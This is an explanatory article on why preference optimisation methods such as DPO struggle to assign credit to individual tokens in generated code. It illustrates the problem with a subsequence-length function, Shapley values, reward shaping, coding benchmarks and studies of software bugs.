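# Why preference optimisation is hard in code generation: finding the tokens that make a program pass its tests

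## What does preference optimisation do to the tokens of a program?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Researchers developed the method to fit models to human taste in summaries and dialogue, where people marked the answers. For code, a machine can do the marking by running both programs on a set of tests and preferring the one that passes. However, the mark applies to the whole program, which may be hundreds of tokens (small pieces of text) long, only a few of which decided the result.

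### Writing a program and testing it

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a name, an operator or a run of spaces. Given the prompt and the text written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, then the process repeats. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) sampled from Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, until it began a new function, class or similar block, and cut the text there. They also gave Codex special tokens for runs of whitespace, which let it represent Python code with about 30% fewer tokens.

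The probability of a complete program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a program of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ its token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before that one, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, the usual name for a model in training, viewed as a set of next-token probabilities.

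A unit test calls the finished function on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Chen and colleagues preferred unit tests to measuring how closely a program resembles a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. On their samples, programs that computed the wrong thing often scored higher on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, than programs equivalent to the reference solution. Passing the tests shows only that a program is right on the inputs in the test suite.

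The example used throughout is a prompt that asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of numbers and returns the length of its longest strictly increasing subsequence. This length is the largest number of elements one can keep, in their original order, so that each is greater than the one before. Here are two answers.

```
# chosen: passes the tests                     # rejected: fails a test
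def lis(a):                                    def lis(a):
  best = [1] * len(a)                            best = [1] * len(a)
  for i in range(len(a)):                        for i in range(len(a)):
    for j in range(i):                             for j in range(i):
      if a[i] > a[j]:                                if a[i] >= a[j]:
        best[i] = max(best[i], best[j] + 1)            best[i] = max(best[i], best[j] + 1)
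  return max(best)                               return max(best)
```

Each entry `best[i]` holds the length of the longest subsequence that ends at element `i`. On the list [1, 3, 3, 5], the left-hand function fills `best` with 1, 2, 2, 3 and returns 3, which is correct. The right-hand function accepts the second 3 as a continuation of the first, fills `best` with 1, 2, 3, 4 and returns 4. The only difference is that the right-hand function uses `>=` where the task needs `>`. The two functions agree on any list without repeated values, and even on some lists with them, such as [3, 1, 2, 3], for which both return 3. Both programs would have passed a test suite that contained no input on which they differ.

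### From test results to preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, built their pairs with a very simple method. They collected programming problems and tests from the internet, including the competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces, had the model write eight answers to each problem, and ran the tests. They marked a program as chosen if its output matched the expected output, and as rejected otherwise. They picked one random pair per problem, which gave them roughly 3,000 pairs.

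A problem yields no pair if the model always solves it or never solves it. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 programs for each of 384 training problems from StarCoder-1B, a code model with one billion parameters. Only 183 problems had the required minimum of two passing programs and one failing program. On every pass through the data, they drew a new random pair for each of these problems. Two such programs may differ in algorithm, variable names and length, so the one-token difference in the example above is unusually clean.

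Where nobody has written tests, the model can write them too, but they are less reliable. *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger model to check an existing dataset built from a model's own programs and tests, and found only 48% of the answers correct. To build better pairs, it joins the program that passes the most tests to the hardest test it passes, and uses this as the chosen response. The rejected response is a program that fails an easy test, joined to that test. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead scores programs and tests together. For each prompt, a model writes 15 programs along with tests. A program's score rises when it passes high-scoring tests, and a test's score rises when high-scoring programs pass it. Ten rounds of updates produce a ranking, which yielded 93,000 pairs for correctness and another 21,000 in which the chosen program is the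 faster one.

The source of the programs in the preference pairs also matters. When Miao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on pairs of its own samples, its score rose on all four of their benchmarks. When they used pairs written by another model, CodeQwen1.5, its score fell below its starting point on three of the four. Both datasets were offline, meaning fixed before training began, so neither run was on-policy in the strict sense, which requires drawing fresh samples from the policy as it changes.

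### The DPO loss

The standard way to train on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived from an older, more cumbersome procedure. In that procedure, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training.

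The derivation starts from the policy that would solve this penalised problem exactly. For that policy, the reward of an answer can be written in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

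$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one.
- $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it.
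- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with $\theta$ for the parameters that training adjusts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how firmly the reference model holds the policy back.

The margin, $\Delta$, is the quantity inside the large round brackets. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms and the margin are zero, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability, relative to the reference model, faster than the rejected one does. It can also fall while both answers lose probability, which matters when the two programs are nearly identical.

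A training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is close to 1 for a pair that the policy still ranks incorrectly and close to 0 for one that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. This factor scales the DPO update for each pair as a whole.

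Training on rejected programs as well as chosen ones appears to help. Miao and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone, which means training the model to reproduce them. CodeQwen1.5 scored 82.9% on the HumanEval benchmark before either method, 79.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 87.8% after DPO. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation. In their experiments, fine-tuning on correct solutions also raised the probability of incorrect ones.

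### The same loss, token by token

The probability of a program is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Write $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model:

$$\rho_t = \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{where } p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \text{ and } p_t^{\text{ref}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

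With $\rho^+_t$ for the chosen program and $\rho^-_t$ for the rejected one, the margin in the DPO loss becomes

$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T^+} \rho^+_t \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} \rho^-_t .$$

Every token of the chosen program enters $\Delta$ with the coefficient $\beta$, and every token of the rejected program with $-\beta$. The gradient has the same form, with a common factor of $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ multiplying every token's contribution. In the failing version of `lis`, `def`, `best` and both `for` loops therefore get the same weight as the faulty `>=`.

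Even when the loss weights every token equally, it changes some more than others. The gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the policy already gives that token. The logit of a colon that the model gave 99.9% probability therefore hardly changes, while that of an operator it was uncertain about changes much more. This acts as a rough built-in filter, but it selects tokens by the model's uncertainty, and the model can be just as uncertain about a variable name that has no effect on any test.

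Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of an output contributed to its final result. It arises here because the training signal is an outcome reward, one score for the whole program. Finer grading does not remove the problem, because all the tokens still share a single score. For example, one scheme that Miao and colleagues describe gives +1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing one, −0.6 for a crash while running and −1 for code that does not compile.

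The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DPO as leaving token-level credit assignment implicit. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) suggests that DPO can still learn it. The paper proves that the token log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, can represent any token-level reward, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues also planted two errors in a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, a salary of 250,000 in place of 38,000 and a "management position" in place of an entry-level one. The log-ratios from a DPO-trained model changed at the wrong words and stayed much the same elsewhere.

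The proof shows what the log-ratios can represent, but what they represent after training depends on the training data. The demonstration uses a handful of examples, and the researchers asked for larger studies. It also concerns errors that a reader can find by checking the summary against the post. A program's failure is harder to divide among its tokens, because it comes from the tokens acting together when the program runs.

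The obvious remedy is to let the weights differ. Give each token a weight $w_t$ and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{w} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T^+} w^+_t \rho^+_t \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} w^-_t \rho^-_t\right)\right].$$

If every weight is 1, this is DPO. A weight of 0 removes a token from the loss, and the share of tokens with weight 0 is the mask sparsity. Suppose `>` and `>=` are single tokens, and someone who knew where the bug was gave them weight 1 and every other token weight 0. The margin would reduce to $\beta(\rho_{>} - \rho_{\geq})$, and the loss would compare the two operators at the one place where the choice between them decides the result. In a program of 80 tokens, the mask sparsity would be 79/80.

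Christopoulou and colleagues use a version that also subtracts a term from the margin. At each position, this term measures how far the policy's whole next-token distribution has moved from the reference model's, and it has its own token weights. One set of weights controls how much a token counts towards the preference, and the other controls how strongly the term keeps the policy close to the reference model at that position.

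The formula does not specify where the weights come from. They may come from a small network trained alongside the policy, from a comparison of the two programs, from a record of what happened when the program ran, or from an estimate of how each token changed the chance of passing.

### KTO, PPO and GRPO

Three other training methods are common in work on code, and all start from the same kind of score for a whole program.

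Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers, each marked good or bad, instead of pairs. It compares an answer's total log-ratio with a baseline, which estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. Training pushes the log-ratios of good answers above the baseline and those of bad answers below it. Not needing pairs suits code, where a hard problem may yield nine failing programs and one that passes.

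Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and limits how far one update can change a token's probability. It weights each token by its advantage, which is how much choosing that token changes the expected final reward compared with the policy's average choice at that point. But the score arrives only at the last token, as *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) points out, so PPO has to compute the advantages of earlier tokens from a learned estimate of the reward still to come.

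Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't use that estimate. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and gives the result to every token in that answer. Suppose a program earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two programs out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so every token in a passing program gets +0.75 and every token in a failing one gets −0.25. These values are then usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

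### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments in this field report results on the same few sets of programming problems, and the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$ of samples per problem, count the $c$ that pass, and average this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

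If two of ten sampled programs pass, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. A method can raise pass@1 and lower pass@5, for instance by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve while narrowing the range of programs it tries.

HumanEval comes from the same paper. It has 164 hand-written problems, each with the opening line of a Python function, a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests. HumanEval+ has the same problems with about 80 times as many tests.

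*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python problems written by crowdworkers, with three tests each. Of these, 500 are for testing, 374 for fine-tuning, 10 for prompt examples and the remaining 90 for validation. Many later papers use a smaller selection. *FGIT* (2025) gives its size as 378 problems and describes a stricter version, MBPP+, with 35 times as many tests.

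BigCodeBench is closer to everyday programming, since its 1,140 tasks require calls to existing software libraries. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), the benchmark uses 139 libraries, and a task needs 2.8 of them on average. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that each task has 5.6 tests on average and that the tests cover 99% of the branches in the code. BigCodeBench-Hard consists of the 148 hardest tasks.

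*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so that one can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Scores for several models dropped sharply on these newer problems. The benchmark has no fixed size. It held 511 problems in May 2024, with about 17 tests each, and the latest release has 1,055, according to *live code bench*, a documentation page for the evaluation tool EvalScope. Most papers report results for a window of dates within one release, so a score means little without those dates.

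| Benchmark | Problems | Value of one problem, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 164 | 0.61 |
| MBPP, original test set | 500 | 0.20 |
| MBPP and MBPP+, smaller selection | 378 | 0.26 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 0.09 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 0.68 |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2024 | 511 | 0.20 |
| LiveCodeBench, latest release | 1,055 | 0.09 |

Some of these benchmarks are now too easy for the strongest models. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts the best HumanEval results above 95%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on its public leaderboard, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), because scores have levelled off, with Claude Fable 5.1 in first place at 90.52%. The benchmarks still separate the much smaller models that researchers use to compare training methods.

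These benchmarks are small, so the reported gains amount to only a few problems. DPO raised CodeQwen1.5's score on HumanEval from 82.9% to 87.8%, or from 136 solved problems to 144. On MBPP, the same model went from 78.3% to 80.4%. Miao and colleagues describe MBPP as 500 problems, but with one answer per problem, no whole number out of 500 gives 78.3%, whereas 296 out of 378 does. If they used the smaller selection of 378 problems, the gain there is also eight problems. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a gain of two percentage points is three problems.

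## Why can a passing grade not be divided among tokens?

A program passes or fails because of all its tokens together, so each token's contribution depends on the others. Several reasonable ways of dividing the result among the tokens therefore give different answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this difficulty as one reason credit assignment is still an active research problem. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) illustrates its effect on training with a generated database query that was wrong only in the column it selected. Every token in the query shared one advantage, and credit from other rewards outweighed the penalty for the wrong result. Training therefore reinforced the whole query, including the wrong column.

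### Sums and conjunctions

In a simple model of sentiment, every word has a fixed score, and a film review's score is the sum of its words' scores. Suppose "superb" scores +3, "dragged" scores −1 and every other word scores 0. The review "The acting was superb but the ending dragged" then scores 2. Deleting "superb" lowers the score by 3, as it would in any other review.

If a program of 40 tokens passes only when all 40 are right, its grade is a conjunction of 40 conditions, one per token. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Spoiling any one token lowers the score from 1 to 0, so if we measure a token's contribution by that drop, every token contributed 1. The contributions then add up to 40, although the program's score is only 1.

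The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, removes this overcounting. Imagine that the tokens arrive one at a time in a random order, and note how much the grade rises when each one arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

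Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $S$ is a group of tokens that does not include token $i$, and $v(S)$ is the grade when only the tokens in $S$ are in place. The fraction is the share of orderings of the tokens in which exactly those in $S$ come before token $i$.

For the review, the square bracket always equals the word's own score, so the word's Shapley value is that score. For the program, the bracket is 1 if $S$ contains all 39 other tokens and 0 otherwise. The fraction for that $S$ is $39!\,0!/40! = 1/40$, so every token gets 1/40.

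These shares add up to 1, but they are all the same. The word `def` gets as much credit as an operator that was easy to get wrong, just as it does in DPO and GRPO. The calculation is even less useful for a failing program. Suppose 39 tokens are right and one is wrong. No group of the tokens as written passes the tests, so every $v(S)$ is 0 and so is every Shapley value, including that of the wrong token. To blame that token, we have to compare it with the right one, which means we must already know a correct program. If two tokens are wrong, correcting only one still leaves the program failing.

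Taking logarithms does not divide a passing grade among tokens, because whether a token is right depends on the tokens around it. If each token were right or wrong independently, the chance of passing would be a product of 40 probabilities, and its logarithm would be a sum with one term per token.

Christopoulou and colleagues draw a similar contrast from their experiments with DPO. After they trained a model on film reviews, the log-ratios were high on a few words with a clear polarity, such as "weak" and the "pretty" in "pretty good", along with some stray words. For code, they found it hard to say which tokens are more responsible for a program running correctly, because the program's entire structure has to follow rules of syntax and meaning.

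### Renamed variables, two repairs and a late symptom

The two versions of `lis` show this dependence. The name `best` occurs five times in the passing version. Changing all five to `length` doesn't change what the function does. Changing only the one in the last line makes Python stop with an error, because `length` has no value. Changing one of the three in the line that updates `best[i]` causes the same error on any list in which a later number exceeds an earlier one. With a list such as [3, 2, 1], Python never reaches that line, so the function still returns the correct answer, 1.

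With reasonable tests, the program fails if only some of the five changes are made, but passes if all five are. The total effect of the five changes is therefore 0, and since their Shapley values must be equal and add up to that total, each value is 0. That is a fair description of the complete renaming, but it doesn't show that any one change alone would make the program fail.

The failing version also has more than one repair. The obvious one replaces `>=` with `>`. Another keeps `>=` and changes the line below it:

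```
      if a[i] >= a[j]:
        best[i] = max(best[i], best[j] + (a[i] != a[j]))
```

Python counts a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0 in an addition, so the length grows by 1 when the two numbers differ and stays the same when they are equal. This function is also correct and returns 3 on [1, 3, 3, 5]. Compared with this version, the failing program's `>=` is correct, and its mistake is the `1` in `best[j] + 1`.

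The wrong output appears some distance from either of these tokens. On [1, 3, 3, 5], the failing function accepts the second 3 at the third of its six comparisons and stores 3 in `best[2]`, where 2 belongs. The last pass through the outer loop carries the error into `best[3]`. The final line, which is the same in the passing version, then correctly returns the largest entry.

A faulty step can also leave the output unchanged. On [3, 1, 2, 3], the failing function compares the last 3 with the first, accepts it and stores 2 in `best[3]`, where the passing version still has 1. The next comparison, with the number 1, raises the passing version's value to 2 as well. The values match from then on, and both functions return 3.

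### Three meanings of "responsible"

A programmer who asks which token was responsible for a failure usually wants to know what to change. In this sense, the responsible token is the one that a repair would replace. `lis` can be repaired in at least two ways, so the answer depends on which repair is chosen.

Someone stepping through the program may instead want to find where execution first goes wrong, which requires a standard for what should have happened. Compared with the original passing version, the failing one first goes wrong when it accepts the second 3 and enters the branch below the comparison. But entering that branch is correct in the version that keeps `>=`, so by that standard the first error is storing the 3 in `best[2]`.

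A training method needs to know which choices to make more or less often, so for this purpose the relevant quantity is the advantage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, give the standard definition:

$$A^{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = Q^{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(x, y_{<t}).$$

$Q^\pi$ is the expected total reward if the policy $\pi$ writes token $y_t$ next and then finishes the text in its usual way. $V^\pi$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over all the tokens the policy might write at that point. If the only reward is 1 for a program that passes, both are chances of passing, and the formula becomes

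$$A^{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{pass} \mid x, y_{\le t}) - \Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{pass} \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Adding this up over all the tokens of a program cancels every term except the first and the last. If $R$ is the program's grade, 1 or 0, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = R - \Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{pass} \mid x).$$

The advantage exactly divides the difference between the actual result and the result expected from the prompt alone. But how it divides this difference among the tokens depends on the policy as well as the program.

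Suppose two policies both happen to write the failing `lis`. Both pass 90% of the time after writing `>`. After writing `>=`, the first policy nearly always continues with `best[j] + 1` and passes only 10% of the time. The second usually corrects for the `>=` in the next line, so it still passes 90% of the time. Suppose also that the first policy writes `>` 75% of the time and `>=` 25% of the time, and that neither policy recovers once it has written the `1`.

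| Point in the failing program | First policy: chance of passing | Advantage of the last token | Second policy: chance of passing | Advantage of the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operator | 0.70 | | 0.90 | |
| After `>=` | 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| After the `1` in `best[j] + 1` | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.90 |

The program and its failed test are the same in both cases, but most of the loss falls on `>=` for the first policy and all of it falls on the `1` for the second. If training turned the first policy into the second, the correct advantages would change as the policy changed.

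The three meanings can also refer to very different parts of a program. Suppose the model writes a program that goes through the list once and adds 1 to a count whenever a number exceeds the last one it counted. On [1, 5, 2, 3], this program counts 1 and 5 and returns 2, but the correct answer is 3, for the subsequence 1, 2, 3. Execution first goes wrong when the program counts the 5. The advantage is probably most negative much earlier, at the tokens that committed the program to keeping a single count instead of a list. A repair would replace most of the function.

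In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, Zhang (2026) objects to calling all such quantities "credit". Zhang defines a token's credit as the expected difference in reward between it and a reference token, when both follow the same text and the same policy finishes the program. Changing the reference, the policy or the test changes the credit. In the example, `>=` gets −0.60 when compared with the first policy's average choice and −0.80 (0.10 − 0.90) when compared with `>`. If the test suite contains no repeated numbers, both programs pass and the operator gets no blame.

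Most of these methods also have no direct way to check intermediate steps. Zhang examined 42 of the papers in detail and counted 32 whose methods explicitly address intermediate correctness being unavailable or only approximate. For example, the prefix of `lis` that ends in `>=` is neither correct nor incorrect until the next line is complete.

Nguyen and colleagues point out another complication in comparing the tokens of two programs directly. Tokens at the same position in a chosen and a rejected answer usually follow different prefixes, so part of any difference between them comes from the prefixes. The two versions of `lis` have the same prefix up to the operator, so the prefix doesn't affect the comparison of `>` with `>=`. After that, every token is identical in both programs, but under the first policy the chance of passing is 0.90 in one and 0.10 in the other. A method that scored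 tokens by $Q^\pi$ would rate the word `best` on the next line far higher in the passing program, although the word didn't change the chance of passing in either.

### Many token rewards fit the same labels

Even unlimited test results would not settle which token rewards are the true ones. Suppose someone wants to give every token a reward $r_t$, which may depend on all the text before it, so that the rewards in each program add up to the program's grade. The simplest solution gives the whole grade to the last token and 0 to all the others. To get a different solution, attach an arbitrary number $\Phi$, called a potential, to every unfinished program, set $\Phi$ to 0 for finished ones, and change the rewards to

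$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(x, y_{\le t}) - \Phi(x, y_{<t}).$$

In the sum over a whole program, each potential along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the potential of the bare prompt is left:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(x).$$

Two programs for the same prompt lose the same amount, so the difference between their totals does not change. Because the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO relies on, uses only that difference, no number of preference labels can distinguish $r$ from $r'$.

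The potentials can be arbitrary. Let $\Phi$ be 5 for every unfinished program that contains the word `for`, and 0 otherwise. Then the first `for` in `lis` gains 5 and the last token loses 5, and these rewards fit the labels as well as any others. Setting $\Phi$ to the policy's chance of passing turns the simplest solution into the advantages defined above. Since every unfinished program has exactly one history, any two sets of token rewards with the same totals differ only by a choice of potentials. Even if we knew the grade of every possible program, we could still choose the value of $\Phi$ freely for each unfinished one.

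Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this change of rewards, known as potential-based reward shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and proved that it never changes the optimal policy. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change may lead to a worse policy, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues use the same kind of change to define when two sets of token rewards are equivalent.

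DPO does arrive at one particular set of token rewards, but its mathematical form makes that choice. According to the same paper, the log-ratios $\rho^*_t$ of a perfectly trained policy satisfy

$$\beta\,\rho^*_t = r_t + V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the shaping formula with $V^*$ as the potential. The star denotes the policy that best balances reward against distance from the reference model, so the log-ratios measure advantages for that policy, not the one that generated the program.

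In the `lis` example the two differ widely. Let the first policy be the reference model, let a pass be worth 1, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. Where the reference model passes with probability $q$, the ideal policy's value is $V^* = \beta \log(1 - q + q\,e^{1/\beta})$. This gives 0.96 before the operator, 0.77 after `>=` and 0 after the `1`. The ideal policy would nearly always recover from `>=`, so that token lowers the value by only 0.19, while the `1` lowers it by 0.77. Under the first policy's own advantages, `>=` accounts for most of the drop.

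Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider ambiguity in a learned reward harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policy, so this ambiguity is harmless when the aim is to find that policy. It does matter when the aim is to find the tokens that caused a failure, because each potential gives a different answer.

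The potentials cancel only if every token counts equally, so training with unequal token weights stops them from cancelling. In the example with the word `for`, a mask that kept `for` and removed the last token would leave a bonus of 5 for any program with a loop. Rewards with the same optimal policy can also differ in how quickly a learner reaches it. Ng, Harada and Russell found that well-chosen potentials can shorten learning substantially. A good division of the grade can therefore be useful even though the labels do not identify it.

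A pair of nearly identical programs narrows the choice somewhat. In the two versions of `lis`, the tokens before the operator are the same and follow the same text, so their rewards are equal and cancel. We can then infer from the label only that the tokens from the operator onwards have a higher total reward in the passing program. The operator alone may not account for the difference, because the later tokens follow different prefixes and may also have different rewards.

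### Random edits and real bugs

The 40-token conjunction is an extreme case, and real programs can change somewhat and still pass their tests. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured how much in *Software Mutational Robustness*. They made one random edit at a time to 22 programs, which had more than 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests between them. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped whole statements in the source code, or single instructions in the assembly code that a compiler produces from it. They made at least 200 variants of each program with each type of edit, for source and assembly code separately. They edited only code that the tests ran, and counted variants that compiled to the same optimised code as one.

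On average, 36.8% of the variants still compiled and passed every test, whereas a strict conjunction would have given 0%. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

Weak tests explain part of the result. On average, 43.7% of edits were harmless in the ordinary software in the study, whose tests ran a little over a third of the statements. The average was 29.8% for a set of programs with thousands of tests each, and 26.7% even for four small sorting programs whose tests ran every statement and instruction. Schulte and colleagues checked 35 of the harmless variants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, ten changed internal variables without consequence, and six did redundant work.

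Harmless edits also accumulate. Starting from an assembly program of fewer than 200 lines, the researchers applied random edits one at a time, keeping only variants that passed the tests, until they had programs 250 edits away from the original. Since so many different texts can pass, it is hard to call any particular token of a passing program necessary.

In another experiment, they planted bugs in 11 programs, withheld the tests that revealed them, and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed the remaining tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed the withheld test. So an edit that looks irrelevant under one set of tests can decide the result under another.

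These figures suggest that a program's test results depend more on some parts of the program than on others, so there may be important tokens for a method to find. However, the figures do not carry over directly to tokens, because copying a whole statement often just repeats harmless work, while replacing a single operator or name may well break a program more often.

In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can agree on where a bug is. Eleven professional software engineers and one researcher worked on 27 real bugs from two widely used programs, `find` and `grep`, of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. For each bug, they received a short report, the source code and a failing test, and had to name the regions of code needed to explain the bug, describe its cause and write a fix. Together they spent 29 working days on the task.

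For most of the bugs, more than 75% of the participants independently named the same main location, and on average 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis. Agreement was lower on the other locations. For the middle half of the bugs, between half and two thirds of participants named the same second location, and between a third and a half named the same third one. Böhme and colleagues conclude that debugging is not subjective, which counts against the idea that blame in a program is arbitrary.

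But the diagnoses they agreed on covered more than a single token. A typical diagnosis referred to ten statements, and most covered several separate regions, often in different functions or files. The questionnaire asked for three to five regions, so the number of regions partly reflects the design of the study. The participants also had a description of the intended behaviour and could reason about the programmer's purpose, while a pass/fail label gives no information about either.

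They agreed less about what to change. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix differed in concept from the original developers' fix. For example, if a program tried to use memory it had never set up, a fix could either set up the memory first or check for the problem and skip the step. Of the 290 fixes submitted, 34% changed only which statements run, 30% changed only the values they compute, and the rest changed both. The two repairs of `lis` differ in the same way, as one changes the comparison and the other changes the addition.

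The study also confirms that symptoms can be far from their causes. Participants rated four bugs as very difficult to diagnose, and three of those had single-line fixes. One of the four was a crash in `grep` caused by a simple mistake with an operator. The program crashed far from the code that had corrupted its memory.

Of the 290 fixes, 282 (97%) made the failing test pass, but the researchers judged only 182 (63%) correct when they reviewed them. More than half of the incorrect fixes broke something that had worked before. An edit that makes a failing test pass may therefore still be wrong, which also affects training on tests.

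### Prose has global properties too

Comparing sentiment with test results exaggerates the difference between prose and code. Even the sentiment of a text is only roughly a sum over its words, since putting "not" before "good" reverses its meaning. Other qualities of prose are much closer to a conjunction. A summary is faithful only if every claim in it agrees with the source, and an argument is valid only if its conclusion follows from all its premises together.

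An invalid argument can also have several repairs. For example, "All squares are rectangles, and this shape is a rectangle, so it is a square" can be repaired by weakening the conclusion to "so it may be a square" or by strengthening the second premise to "this shape is a rectangle with four equal sides". The verdict "invalid" does not indicate which repair to make, and each repair changes different words.

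Experiments by Christopoulou and colleagues also support this. Their method learns which tokens to leave out of the loss. It worked best on code and summaries when it left out relatively few tokens, but it left out more for sentiment. They suggest that correctness, in both code and summaries, is a less well-defined target than sentiment. The important distinction therefore seems to be between properties that depend on a few words and properties that depend on the whole text, and prose has both kinds.

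Prose is usually easier to grade in parts, because a reader can check each claim in a summary against the source. Most readers would give a summary with one wrong figure a better grade than one with five. Under a strict pass/fail rule, however, a program with one wrong operator gets the same grade as a program that does nothing.

Code can also fail locally. When a bracket is missing, Python does not run the program and reports a position that is usually close to the mistake. Code is also far easier to experiment on, because anyone can change one token of `lis` and rerun the tests in a fraction of a second, while a reader has to judge an argument again after a word is changed.

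## What goes wrong when DPO compares two nearly identical programs?

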